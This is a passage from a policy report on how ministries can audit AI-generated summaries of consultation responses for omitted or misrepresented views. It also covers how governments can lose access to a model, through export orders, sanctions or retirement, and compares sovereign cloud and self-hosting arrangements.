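Controlled experiments avoid some of this uncertainty because the researchers choose the instructions and nobody edits the output. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 free-text opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees. Eighteen models from six companies then summarised the opinions.

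To score the summaries, the researchers recruited another 4,500 people. Each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings to score each summary against individual opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores for the eighteen models ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62, and GPT-5 Mini scored highest. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

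To look more closely at minority views, Zhu and colleagues gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Every model represented those who answered yes less well. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers also used software to pick out unusual opinions on all ten original questions, and found an average gap of 0.036 for these, compared with 0.001 for opinions picked at random. Given how they converted the ratings, 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point on a five-point scale, and 0.08 is about 0.6.

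These differences are modest, and a short summary should probably give less space to rare opinions. But even with a modest average difference, a few opinions may have been left out entirely. The study has no human-written summaries for comparison, so it can't show that officials would do better. The scoring model's ratings also matched people's imperfectly, with a correlation of about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect.

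Zhu and colleagues mention sensitivity to the order of the opinions in their introduction, but they found no consistent effect when they tested two models. The evidence that order matters comes from *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* by Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025). They had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. They used four summarising methods on both English and multilingual transcripts, producing 2,000 summaries.

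Their measure has a separate model read only the summary and write down what the summary attributes to each speaker. Software then compares that reconstruction with the original speech. An empty reconstruction means the summary left the speaker out, and one containing claims that the speech doesn't support means the summary misrepresented the speaker. Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers, judged 96 per cent of them accurate and agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time.

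The table shows how a speaker's place in the debate affected the result. The scores are calculated from the coefficients Cunningham and colleagues report for their statistical model. They run from 0 to 1 and are useful only for comparison, so 0.46 doesn't mean that a summary kept 46 per cent of a speech.

| Model | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker | Middle speaker, summary made in stages |
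|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

GPT-5 was the least affected. The Claude models favoured early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and left out many in the middle. Those two are the only open-weight models in the table, and a ministry could run either on modest hardware of its own. Larger open-weight models may do better, but a ministry that brings this work in-house to avoid disclosure should check that the summaries don't leave respondents out.

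Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not solve the problem, but having them work in stages helped. The model first summarised each speech under fixed headings, such as position, argument and proposal. It then combined what the speeches said under each heading and wrote the final summary from that. This raised the middle speaker's score for all five models, although the first speaker's score fell from 0.46 to 0.38 for Claude Sonnet.

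After allowing for speaking order, Cunningham and colleagues found that the Claude models covered left-of-centre parties more fully than others, as did Phi-4 when it worked in stages. The summaries left out more of what the other parties' speakers had said, but did not attribute more false claims to them. The summaries also represented speakers of less widely used languages less well, even when the models worked from official English translations.

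Checking a summary line by line would not reveal this kind of bias, so an official has to start from the responses and look for them in the summary.

The two studies tested different tasks from those a consultation tool such as Consult performs. Consult reads each response separately when it assigns themes, which should limit the effect of order at that stage, but not when the model lists themes from a batch of answers. An official's task is much closer to the experiments if they paste 300 responses into a chat window and ask for a summary.

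### An audit in six steps

A ministry can look for these faults without the provider's help. The steps below use the bus consultation, with 10,000 responses.

#### Keep the raw responses

The ministry numbers every response and stores it exactly as it arrived, before any software cleans it. It also keeps the prompts, the model versions, the output of each stage and the drafts of the report. Without these records, nobody can later tell whether a point is missing because the model omitted it or because an official cut it.

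Keeping the responses doesn't require publishing all of them. ISED removed names from the data it released, but Attard-Frost notes that identifying details remain.

#### Read a random sample by hand

Two officials each read the same random sample of responses and write down the views they find, before seeing the model's themes. Consult's reviewers saw the themes first, which may have influenced their judgement.

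The size of the sample depends on how rare a view the ministry wants to catch. If a share p of responses contains a view, the chance that a sample of n includes it at least once is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A view expressed in 1 per cent of responses has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of appearing at least once in a random sample of 300. A view expressed in one response in a thousand would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance, so reading a sample by hand cannot catch every view.

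The 95 per cent chance applies to a single view. If ten different views each appear in 1 per cent of responses, the chance that the sample includes all ten is about 60 per cent. Readers can also overlook a view that is in the sample. If they recognise it four times out of five, the chance of finding a view that appears in 1 per cent of responses falls to 91 per cent.

A sample can also test the model's counts. If the care worker's point about evening buses appears in 20 of 400 responses, the estimate is 5 per cent. The margin of error, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is:

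margin = 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) = 0.021

The true share among all responses is therefore probably between 3 and 7 per cent. If the model reports 1 per cent, it is missing most of the people who made the point. The margin would be almost the same for 64,600 responses as for 10,000, so large consultations don't need larger samples.

The ministry may need several samples, however. Canada's 26 questions drew about 2,500 answers each on average, but a sample of 300 from the whole set would include only 11 or 12 per question. To check a claim about one question, the ministry has to sample the answers to that question. It should also decide whether to count answers or people, because the average Canadian respondent gave nearly six answers. Copies of a campaign letter need a separate count, or they will crowd other answers out of the sample.

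At two minutes a response, each reader needs about 13 hours to read 400 responses, which is a small amount of work for a national consultation. This checks the summary against the responses, but it cannot show what the wider public thinks, because the people who respond may not be representative. More than a third of the Canadian respondents who named their sector worked in technology, for example, and some civil society groups announced a boycott of the consultation.

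#### Plant views whose number is known

Hand reading gives an estimate of how common a view is, but the ministry knows the exact number if it plants the view itself. Officials add invented responses to a test copy of the data, all making an argument nobody else has made, for example that passengers who pay in cash cannot use the new ticket machines. They might add 10, then 100, then 500, and see when the argument appears in the summary. Some of the responses should be in formal English and others short, angry or badly spelled. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, warns that models learn summarising largely from news and official reports, so they may overlook more casual comments.

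Officials can test for softening in the same way, by planting 100 responses arguing that higher parking charges should pay for the fare cap and 100 arguing that they must not. A good summary will report the dispute. One that instead reports that respondents "raised the question of parking charges" has the fault Geist describes.

The test needs repeating because a model's output varies from run to run. Even if a planted view appears in the summary in ten runs out of ten, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). Thirty successes out of thirty would lower that limit to about 10 per cent. The planted responses must stay out of the real data, so officials should mark each one and delete the test copy afterwards.

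#### Shuffle the order

The ministry runs the same responses through the tool in five random orders. It also runs one order five times, because some differences between runs are due to chance. If the lists of themes vary more when the order changes than when it doesn't, order is influencing the result. To fix this, the ministry processes the responses in stages or smaller batches, since an instruction to treat everyone equally made little difference in the parliamentary study.

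#### Run a swap test

A swap test sends the same responses, with the same instructions and categories, through models from different providers. It is the only step that directly measures dependence on one provider. Since some models have national leanings, at least one should come from another country. Each model should do the whole job alone. ISED used four models but hasn't published separate results, so outsiders can't tell whether Cohere's model would have produced a different summary from the American ones.

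#### Publish the prompts and counts

A count lets readers judge what "many" means. The bus report could state that the model found the argument about evening services in 430 of 10,000 responses, and that people reading responses by hand estimated the share at between 3 and 7 per cent. It should also state how many responses fitted no theme. The ministry can publish the prompts once the consultation closes, when campaigners can no longer write responses to suit them. A newspaper or opposition party could then repeat the analysis with another model, which would be a better test than Geist and BetaKit could run.

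### How to read disagreement between models

If an American model and a French one each decide whether 400 responses mention evening services, and they disagree on 72, the ministry needs to compare that figure with how often its two human readers disagreed on the same responses. If the readers disagreed on 70, the question has no clear answer for many responses, and the models are about as consistent as people. If the readers disagreed on only 12, at least one model is making mistakes that a person would not. In the early Consult study, human labellers agreed on themes only 62 per cent of the time, so a ministry that expected near-perfect agreement from models would reject all of them.

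The direction of the disagreements can reveal more than their number. If they were due to chance, each model would leave out the theme of evening services in about half of the 72 cases, and its total would rarely fall outside the range from 28 to 44. If the American model left it out in 60, it is consistently missing that theme, even though its overall rate of agreement may look normal.

Percentage agreement is misleading for rare themes. If 5 per cent of responses mention evening services, a model that never assigns that theme will still agree with a perfect reader on 95 per cent of responses. The ministry should therefore calculate agreement only on the responses where at least one reader or model assigned the theme.

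#### Models that agree and are wrong

Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a summary is fair than it seems. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the average gap between minority and other opinions was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, American or Chinese. A ministry that replaced one model with another would have seen similar summaries and might have concluded that both were fair.

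Developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, which helps explain why the models overlook similar things. Suppose each of four models misses a certain argument 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all four would miss it together in about one case in 600 (0.2⁴). If the mistakes have a common cause, such as the argument's informal wording, all four could miss it in nearly one case in five. Giving every model the same prompt adds another common cause.

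Taking a majority vote among the models can make this worse. If only one of the four identifies the care worker's argument, the vote removes it. When a ministry is drawing up its list of themes, it should keep anything that any model finds and have a person decide what to drop. Voting is safer later, when the models assign responses to a list that people have approved.

A ministry also can't leave the audit to another model. Zhu and colleagues asked general-purpose models to rate summaries that people had also rated, and the correlation with the human ratings never exceeded 0.4. Newer models may do better, but a ministry would need human ratings to find out. Models are more reliable at narrow tasks that a person can verify, such as extracting what a summary attributes to one speaker.

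Reading responses by hand and planting views among them can both reveal a fault that models share, because neither check depends on a second model being right. If planted arguments disappear with every model, buying one from a different country won't help, and the ministry should instead summarise in stages and have people read the responses that fit no theme. If they disappear with only one model, the ministry should replace that model. If they appear in every model's output but not in the published report, the ministry should check its own editing.

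## How governments lose access to a model

A ministry may have to replace a model that passed all these tests, because the provider has stopped supplying it or a government has ordered the provider to stop. This happened to users of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was a limited version of Mythos 5, a more powerful model that the company had offered to only a few customers because of the model's hacking ability. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order asking for a voluntary scheme in which the government could test such models before release.

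At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. It gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

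The government did not publish the letter, and reports differ on what prompted it. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, traces the order to Amazon researchers who had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it, and that other public models could do the same. Tech Policy Press mentions another explanation, from a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. A foreign ministry using Fable could not have known which account was right, so it had no basis for guessing how long the suspension would last.

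On 26 June the Commerce Department sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, and the partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The restrictions on Fable, which a foreign ministry was more likely to be using, stayed in place.

The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, on conditions set out in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*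 (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce". Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the cutoff, and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon afterwards.

### A private letter as an export control

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department usually does this through published rules. It can also send one company a private "is-informed" letter saying that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China.

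Under American law, technology can be exported without leaving the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian colleague, that can count as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export. This is how the order could apply to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes several ways in which applying these rules to a running service was new. Earlier rules had covered a model's weights, but the department now treated the model itself as controlled technology and counted remote access as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had concluded that remote access to cloud software was not an export, because the customer receives no technology or source code. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress,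 would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had no such power.

The order's geographical reach is also hard to reconcile with the rules it cited. One of them concerns the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item, but the letter required a licence for every foreigner in the world. An American legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and its case was still pending when the department withdrew the controls. The legal basis therefore looks doubtful, but that gives a ministry little protection, because Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening despite thinking it mistaken, and a court would probably have taken longer than 19 days to rule.

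In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule on exports of chips and model weights that gave 18 close allies preferential access, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before its main obligations took effect, but left the underlying powers in place. The letter of June 2026, by contrast, made no exception for allies.

### What other governments asked for

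G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days after the cutoff. President Emmanuel Macron told them and the heads of the AI companies that European economies and the American firms would both be harmed if the United States could cut off access "from one day to the next". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, raised the same concern. Fortune (2026) quotes Andrea Renda, a researcher in Brussels, as saying the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" by the difference in treatment. The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to a Euronews (2026) headline.

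Macron was also trying to restore access to the models. Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks with other leaders and technology executives about giving Europeans access through trusted partners. The negotiations were about joining the list of approved users. A state on that list still depends on whoever controls access, which was the subject of the public complaints. The exemption of 26 June went to American organisations.

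### What a consultation would have lost

The order left all of Anthropic's other models running, and it did not apply to other companies. If Canada had held its AI strategy consultation in June 2026, all four models it used would have kept working. Consult would have too, provided it still ran on GPT-4o or another older model.

Few ministries would have moved a live consultation to Fable when it was three days old. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards, a condition many ministries could not have accepted. A ministry that required zero data retention would have had to use another model from the start.

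Suppose the bus consultation had been running on Fable and lost access halfway through. The team could have switched to an older Claude model within about a day. Because the two models might apply themes differently, the team would have had to rerun all 10,000 responses, including those Fable had already sorted. The computing would have been quick and cheap, but officials would have needed about two more days to check the new results against a sample read by hand. If the team had waited for Fable instead, it would have lost 19 days, almost half of a six-week schedule.

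The June order posed little risk to consultation work. Woodward and Rogoyski are mainly concerned with cyber defence, where a country using last year's model may face attackers using this year's. A consultation has no such opponent, and an older model that analysed responses well before the order will do so equally well after it.

The older models stayed available because the Commerce Department was worried about a specific hacking ability, but the law does not protect them. Mayer Brown warns that the department's reasoning, read broadly, could apply to any company that offers foreigners AI services over the internet. If the department applied it that broadly, a ministry that had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would lose access to both companies' models.

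### Other ways to lose a model

#### Sanctions

American sanctions forbid companies to serve listed people and organisations, so they apply to all of a provider's models, old and new. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Karim Khan, over the court's investigation of Israel. That May, news agencies reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton, a Swiss service.

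Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June 2025 that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "sanctioned official" being disconnected. The accounts are consistent if Khan lost his own access while the court kept its contract. This is only partly reassuring for governments, because a minister or senior adviser can also be sanctioned. By late October the court was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

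On 18 July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49 per cent owned by Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. Within days, Microsoft suspended the email and Teams accounts of Nayara's staff in India. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the service by the end of the month.

Neither case involved a language model, but Microsoft sells its Copilot assistant through the same kind of account. The Nayara case also shows a limit of the inventory. A provider may follow the law of every large market where it does business, so the country where it is legally based is only the most likely source of an order.

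#### Providers' country bans

Companies also decide for themselves which countries to serve. In June 2024 OpenAI gave developers in China about two weeks' notice that it would block their access to its API from 9 July. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, including China, wherever that company operates. A ministry in a country that Anthropic does serve could be affected through a contractor. For example, if a Chinese group bought a majority stake in the Singaporean firm that analyses a ministry's consultations, the firm would lose its right to use Claude.

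#### Releases limited to chosen partners

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find weaknesses in their own software. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 for everyone on 26 June, but at the US government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, clearance for a broad launch came by 8 July, 12 days after the planned launch date.

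A delay like this does not harm a consultation, since nobody has built a tool on a model that is not yet available. It could matter more for official advice. A trade ministry might spend those weeks negotiating with a government whose officials already had the newer model, though it is unclear how much that model would add to a trade briefing.

#### Retirement of a version

Ministries are most likely to lose a model through retirement, because providers eventually withdraw every version of a closed model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the change, and said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Developers could still use GPT-4o at that time through OpenAI's programming interface. Consult used the model through Microsoft's Azure cloud, where Microsoft sets its own retirement dates.

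Providers usually announce a model's retirement in advance, so it should rarely interrupt a consultation, but it leaves a department with less evidence about how its models sort responses. Test results for GPT-4o do not show how its successor will perform, so a department that switches without testing the new model is relying on scores from the old one. An auditor who wants to find out in 2028 why the care worker's point disappeared in 2025 may be unable to rerun the model, which would leave the department's saved outputs as the only record of what it did.

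#### Business failure

No leading model developer appears to have gone bankrupt. The closest case is Builder.ai, a Microsoft-backed London company that sold AI-assisted app building. It began insolvency proceedings in May 2025, and its customers had to find other ways to keep their apps running.

Woodward and Rogoyski consider the large developers commercially fragile because they borrow far more than they earn. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round in May 2026. If investors lost confidence, Woodward and Rogoyski think another firm would probably buy a failing developer. The new owner might keep the main product and raise its price, but shut down older versions that few customers use, and a consultation tool could easily depend on one of those versions.

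### China's hold on its own companies

China's government could also restrict foreigners' access to its companies' models. Under rules that took effect in 2023, it already reviews models before Chinese companies offer them to the public. Compliance Week, a trade publication, argues that Beijing would need only a short list of additions to control which models leave the country. A precedent dates from August 2020, when the commerce ministry added content recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence. This gave Beijing a say in whether TikTok's owner could sell the app to Americans.

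Analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that Beijing might change its policy if, for example, somebody used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. An order restricting foreign access would immediately affect foreigners who use a Chinese company's online service, and it could stop the company from publishing its next set of weights. It could not delete a copy that a ministry had already downloaded. When Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, it promised to publish the weights by 27 July. If Beijing had blocked publication during those eleven days, foreign users would have had access only through a website that Beijing could also close to them.

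### Whether foreign revenue protects foreign customers

Many commentators argue that cutoffs are self-defeating, because American developers need foreign sales to pay for their data centres and customers who fear a cutoff will buy elsewhere. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, writes that European and Asian customers are already looking for "less erratic" suppliers and that Chinese open-weight models are a cheap alternative. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could help Chinese rivals win foreign markets. On this view, Washington will rarely use its power to cut off access, because each use weakens that power.

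The history of GPS gives the argument some support. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Europe, Russia and China went on to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite systems.

Events in June 2026 only partly fit the argument. Foreign revenue did not prevent the order, although Anthropic objected publicly and said the model had been released to hundreds of millions of people. The reaction at the G7 did not deter the government from asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 nine days later. The first customers to regain any access were American, the opposite of what one would expect if lost foreign sales had been the main worry.

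However, the two restrictions lasted only 19 and 12 days. Commercial pressure may have helped to end them, but the evidence is circumstantial, since Lutnick gave Anthropic's security commitments as the reason in his letter. The commercial argument is better support for predicting that Washington won't keep a flagship product off the world market for long than for predicting no cutoffs at all.

Even that prediction depends on providers being unable to tell foreigners from Americans, which could change. Anthropic could not tell them apart, so the order also took the model away from American businesses, which had good reason to complain to their own government. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If providers build such checks,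 a future order could exclude only foreigners, and fewer people with influence in Washington would press for its withdrawal.

The revenue argument is weakest when the target is small. Microsoft would lose little revenue if it cut off one refinery's email accounts, and no provider depends on a single ministry's consultation budget. Buying a lot of American technology gives a country some protection from a general ban, but gives its individual officials and agencies much less protection from sanctions aimed at them.

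### The American review of new models

The US government now reviews frontier models under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains how the review is meant to work. Agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the government asks the developer to let it examine the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that part of it authorises a mandatory licence.

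*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when the legal website Lawfare ran *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026). Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, and allies could lose this kind of early access if the framework does stop developers from sharing.

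Conner had argued for the word "licensing" at greater length for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing system. But the government forced one company to withdraw its models, then two weeks later asked another to delay a launch, which it later cleared. He concludes that any developer now has to treat a request as an instruction. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached much the same conclusion in June.

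The White House disputes this. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were choosing which organisations could use the newest models, and a White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Conner's evidence also comes from only two companies in a single summer. It strongly suggests pressure during those weeks, but is weaker evidence of a permanent system with settled standards. This distinction may matter less to a foreign government than the secrecy, because under a published licensing law it would at least know when it could expect access and on what grounds it might lose it.

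A later agreement added safety promises but did not settle that question. On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced a voluntary accord that includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the commitments with deadlines concerns foreign customers. An official planning a consultation for the spring can reasonably expect a widely used model to remain available, but should not build the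 timetable around an unreleased one.

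## Choosing where the model runs and who operates it

An order like June's works because the provider, or a host it supplies, can switch the model off. A ministry that gets its model another way may be subject to orders from a different government, or only from its own. It can choose from four main arrangements for using an existing model. In the table, a "sovereign cloud" is a cloud service whose seller promises to keep data or operations under local control.

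| | Foreign provider's own service | Foreign model in a regional or sovereign cloud | Closed model from a domestic or allied company | Open-weight model on government machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The provider and host can read the text and answer to foreign law | Depends on who operates the cloud | The provider's country has power, and so does the host's | Only the ministry's own state has power |
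| Framing | The provider controls training, hidden instructions and updates | Training stays the same; the ministry may get a fixed version | Same as any closed model, but the provider may be easier to question | The ministry controls everything except the original training |
| Cutoff | Can happen within hours | Slower if a local company runs the cloud, but still possible | Less likely, though chips and cloud software are often American | The copy keeps running; new versions may not come |
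| Cost | Low for occasional use | Higher than an ordinary cloud | A fee per use, or a licence | Servers and staff, however little the ministry uses them |
| Sorting responses | Good | Good, with the same model | Little public evidence | Probably good enough, after testing |
| Open-ended policy analysis | Strongest | Strong, if the newest models are available | Behind the leaders | Some months behind, on expensive hardware |

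No published study appears to have run one consultation through all four, so the last two rows are judgements from less direct evidence.

### What a sovereign cloud changes

Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed the sovereignty products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and many smaller companies. They found that the large companies' products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. The smaller companies' products also tend to change where a system runs and whose law applies to it, while the model, the cloud software or the chips still come from abroad.

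Some sovereign clouds are ordinary American clouds with added controls, such as local processing and customer-held encryption keys. Microsoft and Amazon also promise to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Such a promise would offer little protection if the company had to comply with the order while the case went on, as Anthropic did in June.

In other sovereign clouds, a local company runs American software. S3NS, majority-owned by the French defence group Thales, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's. Both have sought France's highest security certification for clouds. An American court has less power over a French operator than over Google, so this arrangement reduces the risk of disclosure. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud offers less protection. Its staff all live in the EU, but Amazon owns it through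 German subsidiaries, so it is unclear whether the parent company controls the data.

The most isolated clouds run inside the customer's own buildings with no link to the seller's global network. Their main customers are defence and intelligence agencies. Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how disconnected some of these systems are.

Choosing where the model runs and who operates it doesn't change what the provider trained into it, and a local operator only partly protects against a cutoff. The June letter would also have covered French users of a model in a French-run data centre. A French operator might refuse to obey an American order, but the provider could still withhold new versions and technical support.

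OpenAI sells another variant, OpenAI for Countries, which had 18 national projects by June 2026. About half involve data centres, and many adapt ChatGPT to local languages or services. Customers cannot inspect or alter the underlying model. OpenAI shelved the British data centre project on its own initiative, which shows that a plan for local hosting can still depend on a foreign company's decision.

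Stanford HAI, which published the survey, has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the four researchers advises Google. The central finding is unflattering to those funders, which makes it more credible, but the advice to accept some dependence on American companies suits them better. The survey also relies on public announcements, so it is good evidence of what companies sell but little evidence of how a sovereign cloud would hold up against a real order.

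### A provider at home or in an allied country

A Canadian ministry that buys from Cohere can question the company under Canadian law. A German ministry that buys from Mistral depends on a company in another EU country, which is a smaller political risk than depending on a US company. The ministry can often choose the host too. Lu and colleagues list Cohere among the vendors that sell dedicated copies of their models for this purpose. They also describe a partnership that France and Germany announced in November 2025 with Mistral and the German software company SAP. The partnership will serve public administration from European data centres, and a board of European nationals will oversee it.

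A provider's nationality can change when another company buys it. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Cohere is acquiring Aleph Alpha, a German developer that marketed itself on sovereignty. A German agency that chose Aleph Alpha because it was German would then have to list a Canadian parent company in its inventory. This may not matter much, since Canada is a close ally, but an acquisition by an American company would bring back the exposure the agency had tried to avoid. A contract can cover a change of ownership only if the issue is raised before signing.

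These companies are also behind on difficult work. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge in its index. In October, six models shared first place across those tests, and none were from Cohere or Mistral. Sorting responses is easier than most of those tests, but ISED published no separate results for the Cohere model it used.

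### Self-hosting in the UK trade department

The UK's Department for Business and Trade runs open-weight models itself. In *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*, Lambert (2025) explains that the department's staff wanted to use language models on material too sensitive for public tools, such as trade negotiating positions. Interviews with staff identified four main uses: finding topics in the articles of free trade agreements, extracting data from long documents, analysing consultation responses and measuring sentiment in parliamentary debates.

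Some teams had already tried open-weight models on ordinary processors, but these were too slow for the more powerful models. The department therefore added graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, to its internal data platform. The models run in a private area with no connection to the public internet, and only authorised staff can use them. The department also wrote a small software package so that analysts could call the models from their own code. A first trial with 15 users had no critical problems. This shows that a department can set up such a system, but Lambert reports no costs and no scores for how accurately the models read responses.

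Cost was one of the biggest difficulties. To reduce it, the department shared machines among several teams, chose a few models that suited many projects, and tested how much quality larger models lost when run on smaller machines.

"Self-hosted" is slightly misleading here, because the computers belong to Amazon. The department selects and operates the models through SageMaker, an Amazon cloud service. An inventory would list the host as an American company, and American law on data abroad would still apply to that company. But the department is in a better position than a customer of a closed model, because if Amazon closed the department's account, the department could load the same weights onto another company's machines.

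### A Portuguese public service on local hardware

Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, went further and used machines on their own premises. The University of Lisbon researchers worked with the agency that runs gov.pt, Portugal's government portal, to build a rival to the portal's official chatbot. The official chatbot, supplied by a large global technology company, answers questions about more than 2,300 public services, from passports to pensions.

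Their best system uses Gervásio 70B, a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with extra training on Portuguese text. For each question, the software searches a copy of the portal's pages and uses the model to check whether the question is about public services. If it is, the model receives up to three relevant pages to answer from. The team also stored each weight in 4 bits, which is less precise but lets a large model fit on cheaper hardware.

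The test had 146 direct questions and a wordier version of each, 292 in all. Another language model compared every answer with a correct one and scored the match from 0 to 5.

| System | Direct questions | Wordier questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with search | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Official gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B without search | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B without search | 3.29 | 3.45 |
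| Gervásio 8B with search | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The local system and the official one are best regarded as tied. Branco and colleagues give no margin of error, and Llama 3.3 70B, the model on which Gervásio is based, scored the answers and may have given higher scores to those phrased like its own. The local system also scored zero on 6 per cent of the valid questions because it rejected them as off-topic.

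Search raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score on direct questions by 0.61, more than twice the gain from the Portuguese training. This is encouraging for consultation work, where the software also supplies the text and the model needs to recall little. The small model's poor score is a reason not to choose the cheapest option. But answering a question from three pages differs from sorting thousands of opinions, and small open-weight models did badly on the parliamentary debates.

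The system runs locally, but it is not wholly Portuguese because its base model is American. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) specifies that a model built on open weights is not "fully open and sovereign" unless its original training data and methods are also public. Even so, nobody abroad can read the questions or turn the system off.

Branco and colleagues think public agencies can comfortably afford the cost, but they don't give a price. They describe the hardware, a machine with ten Nvidia L40 GPUs, and how fast it ran.

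### How much computing a consultation needs

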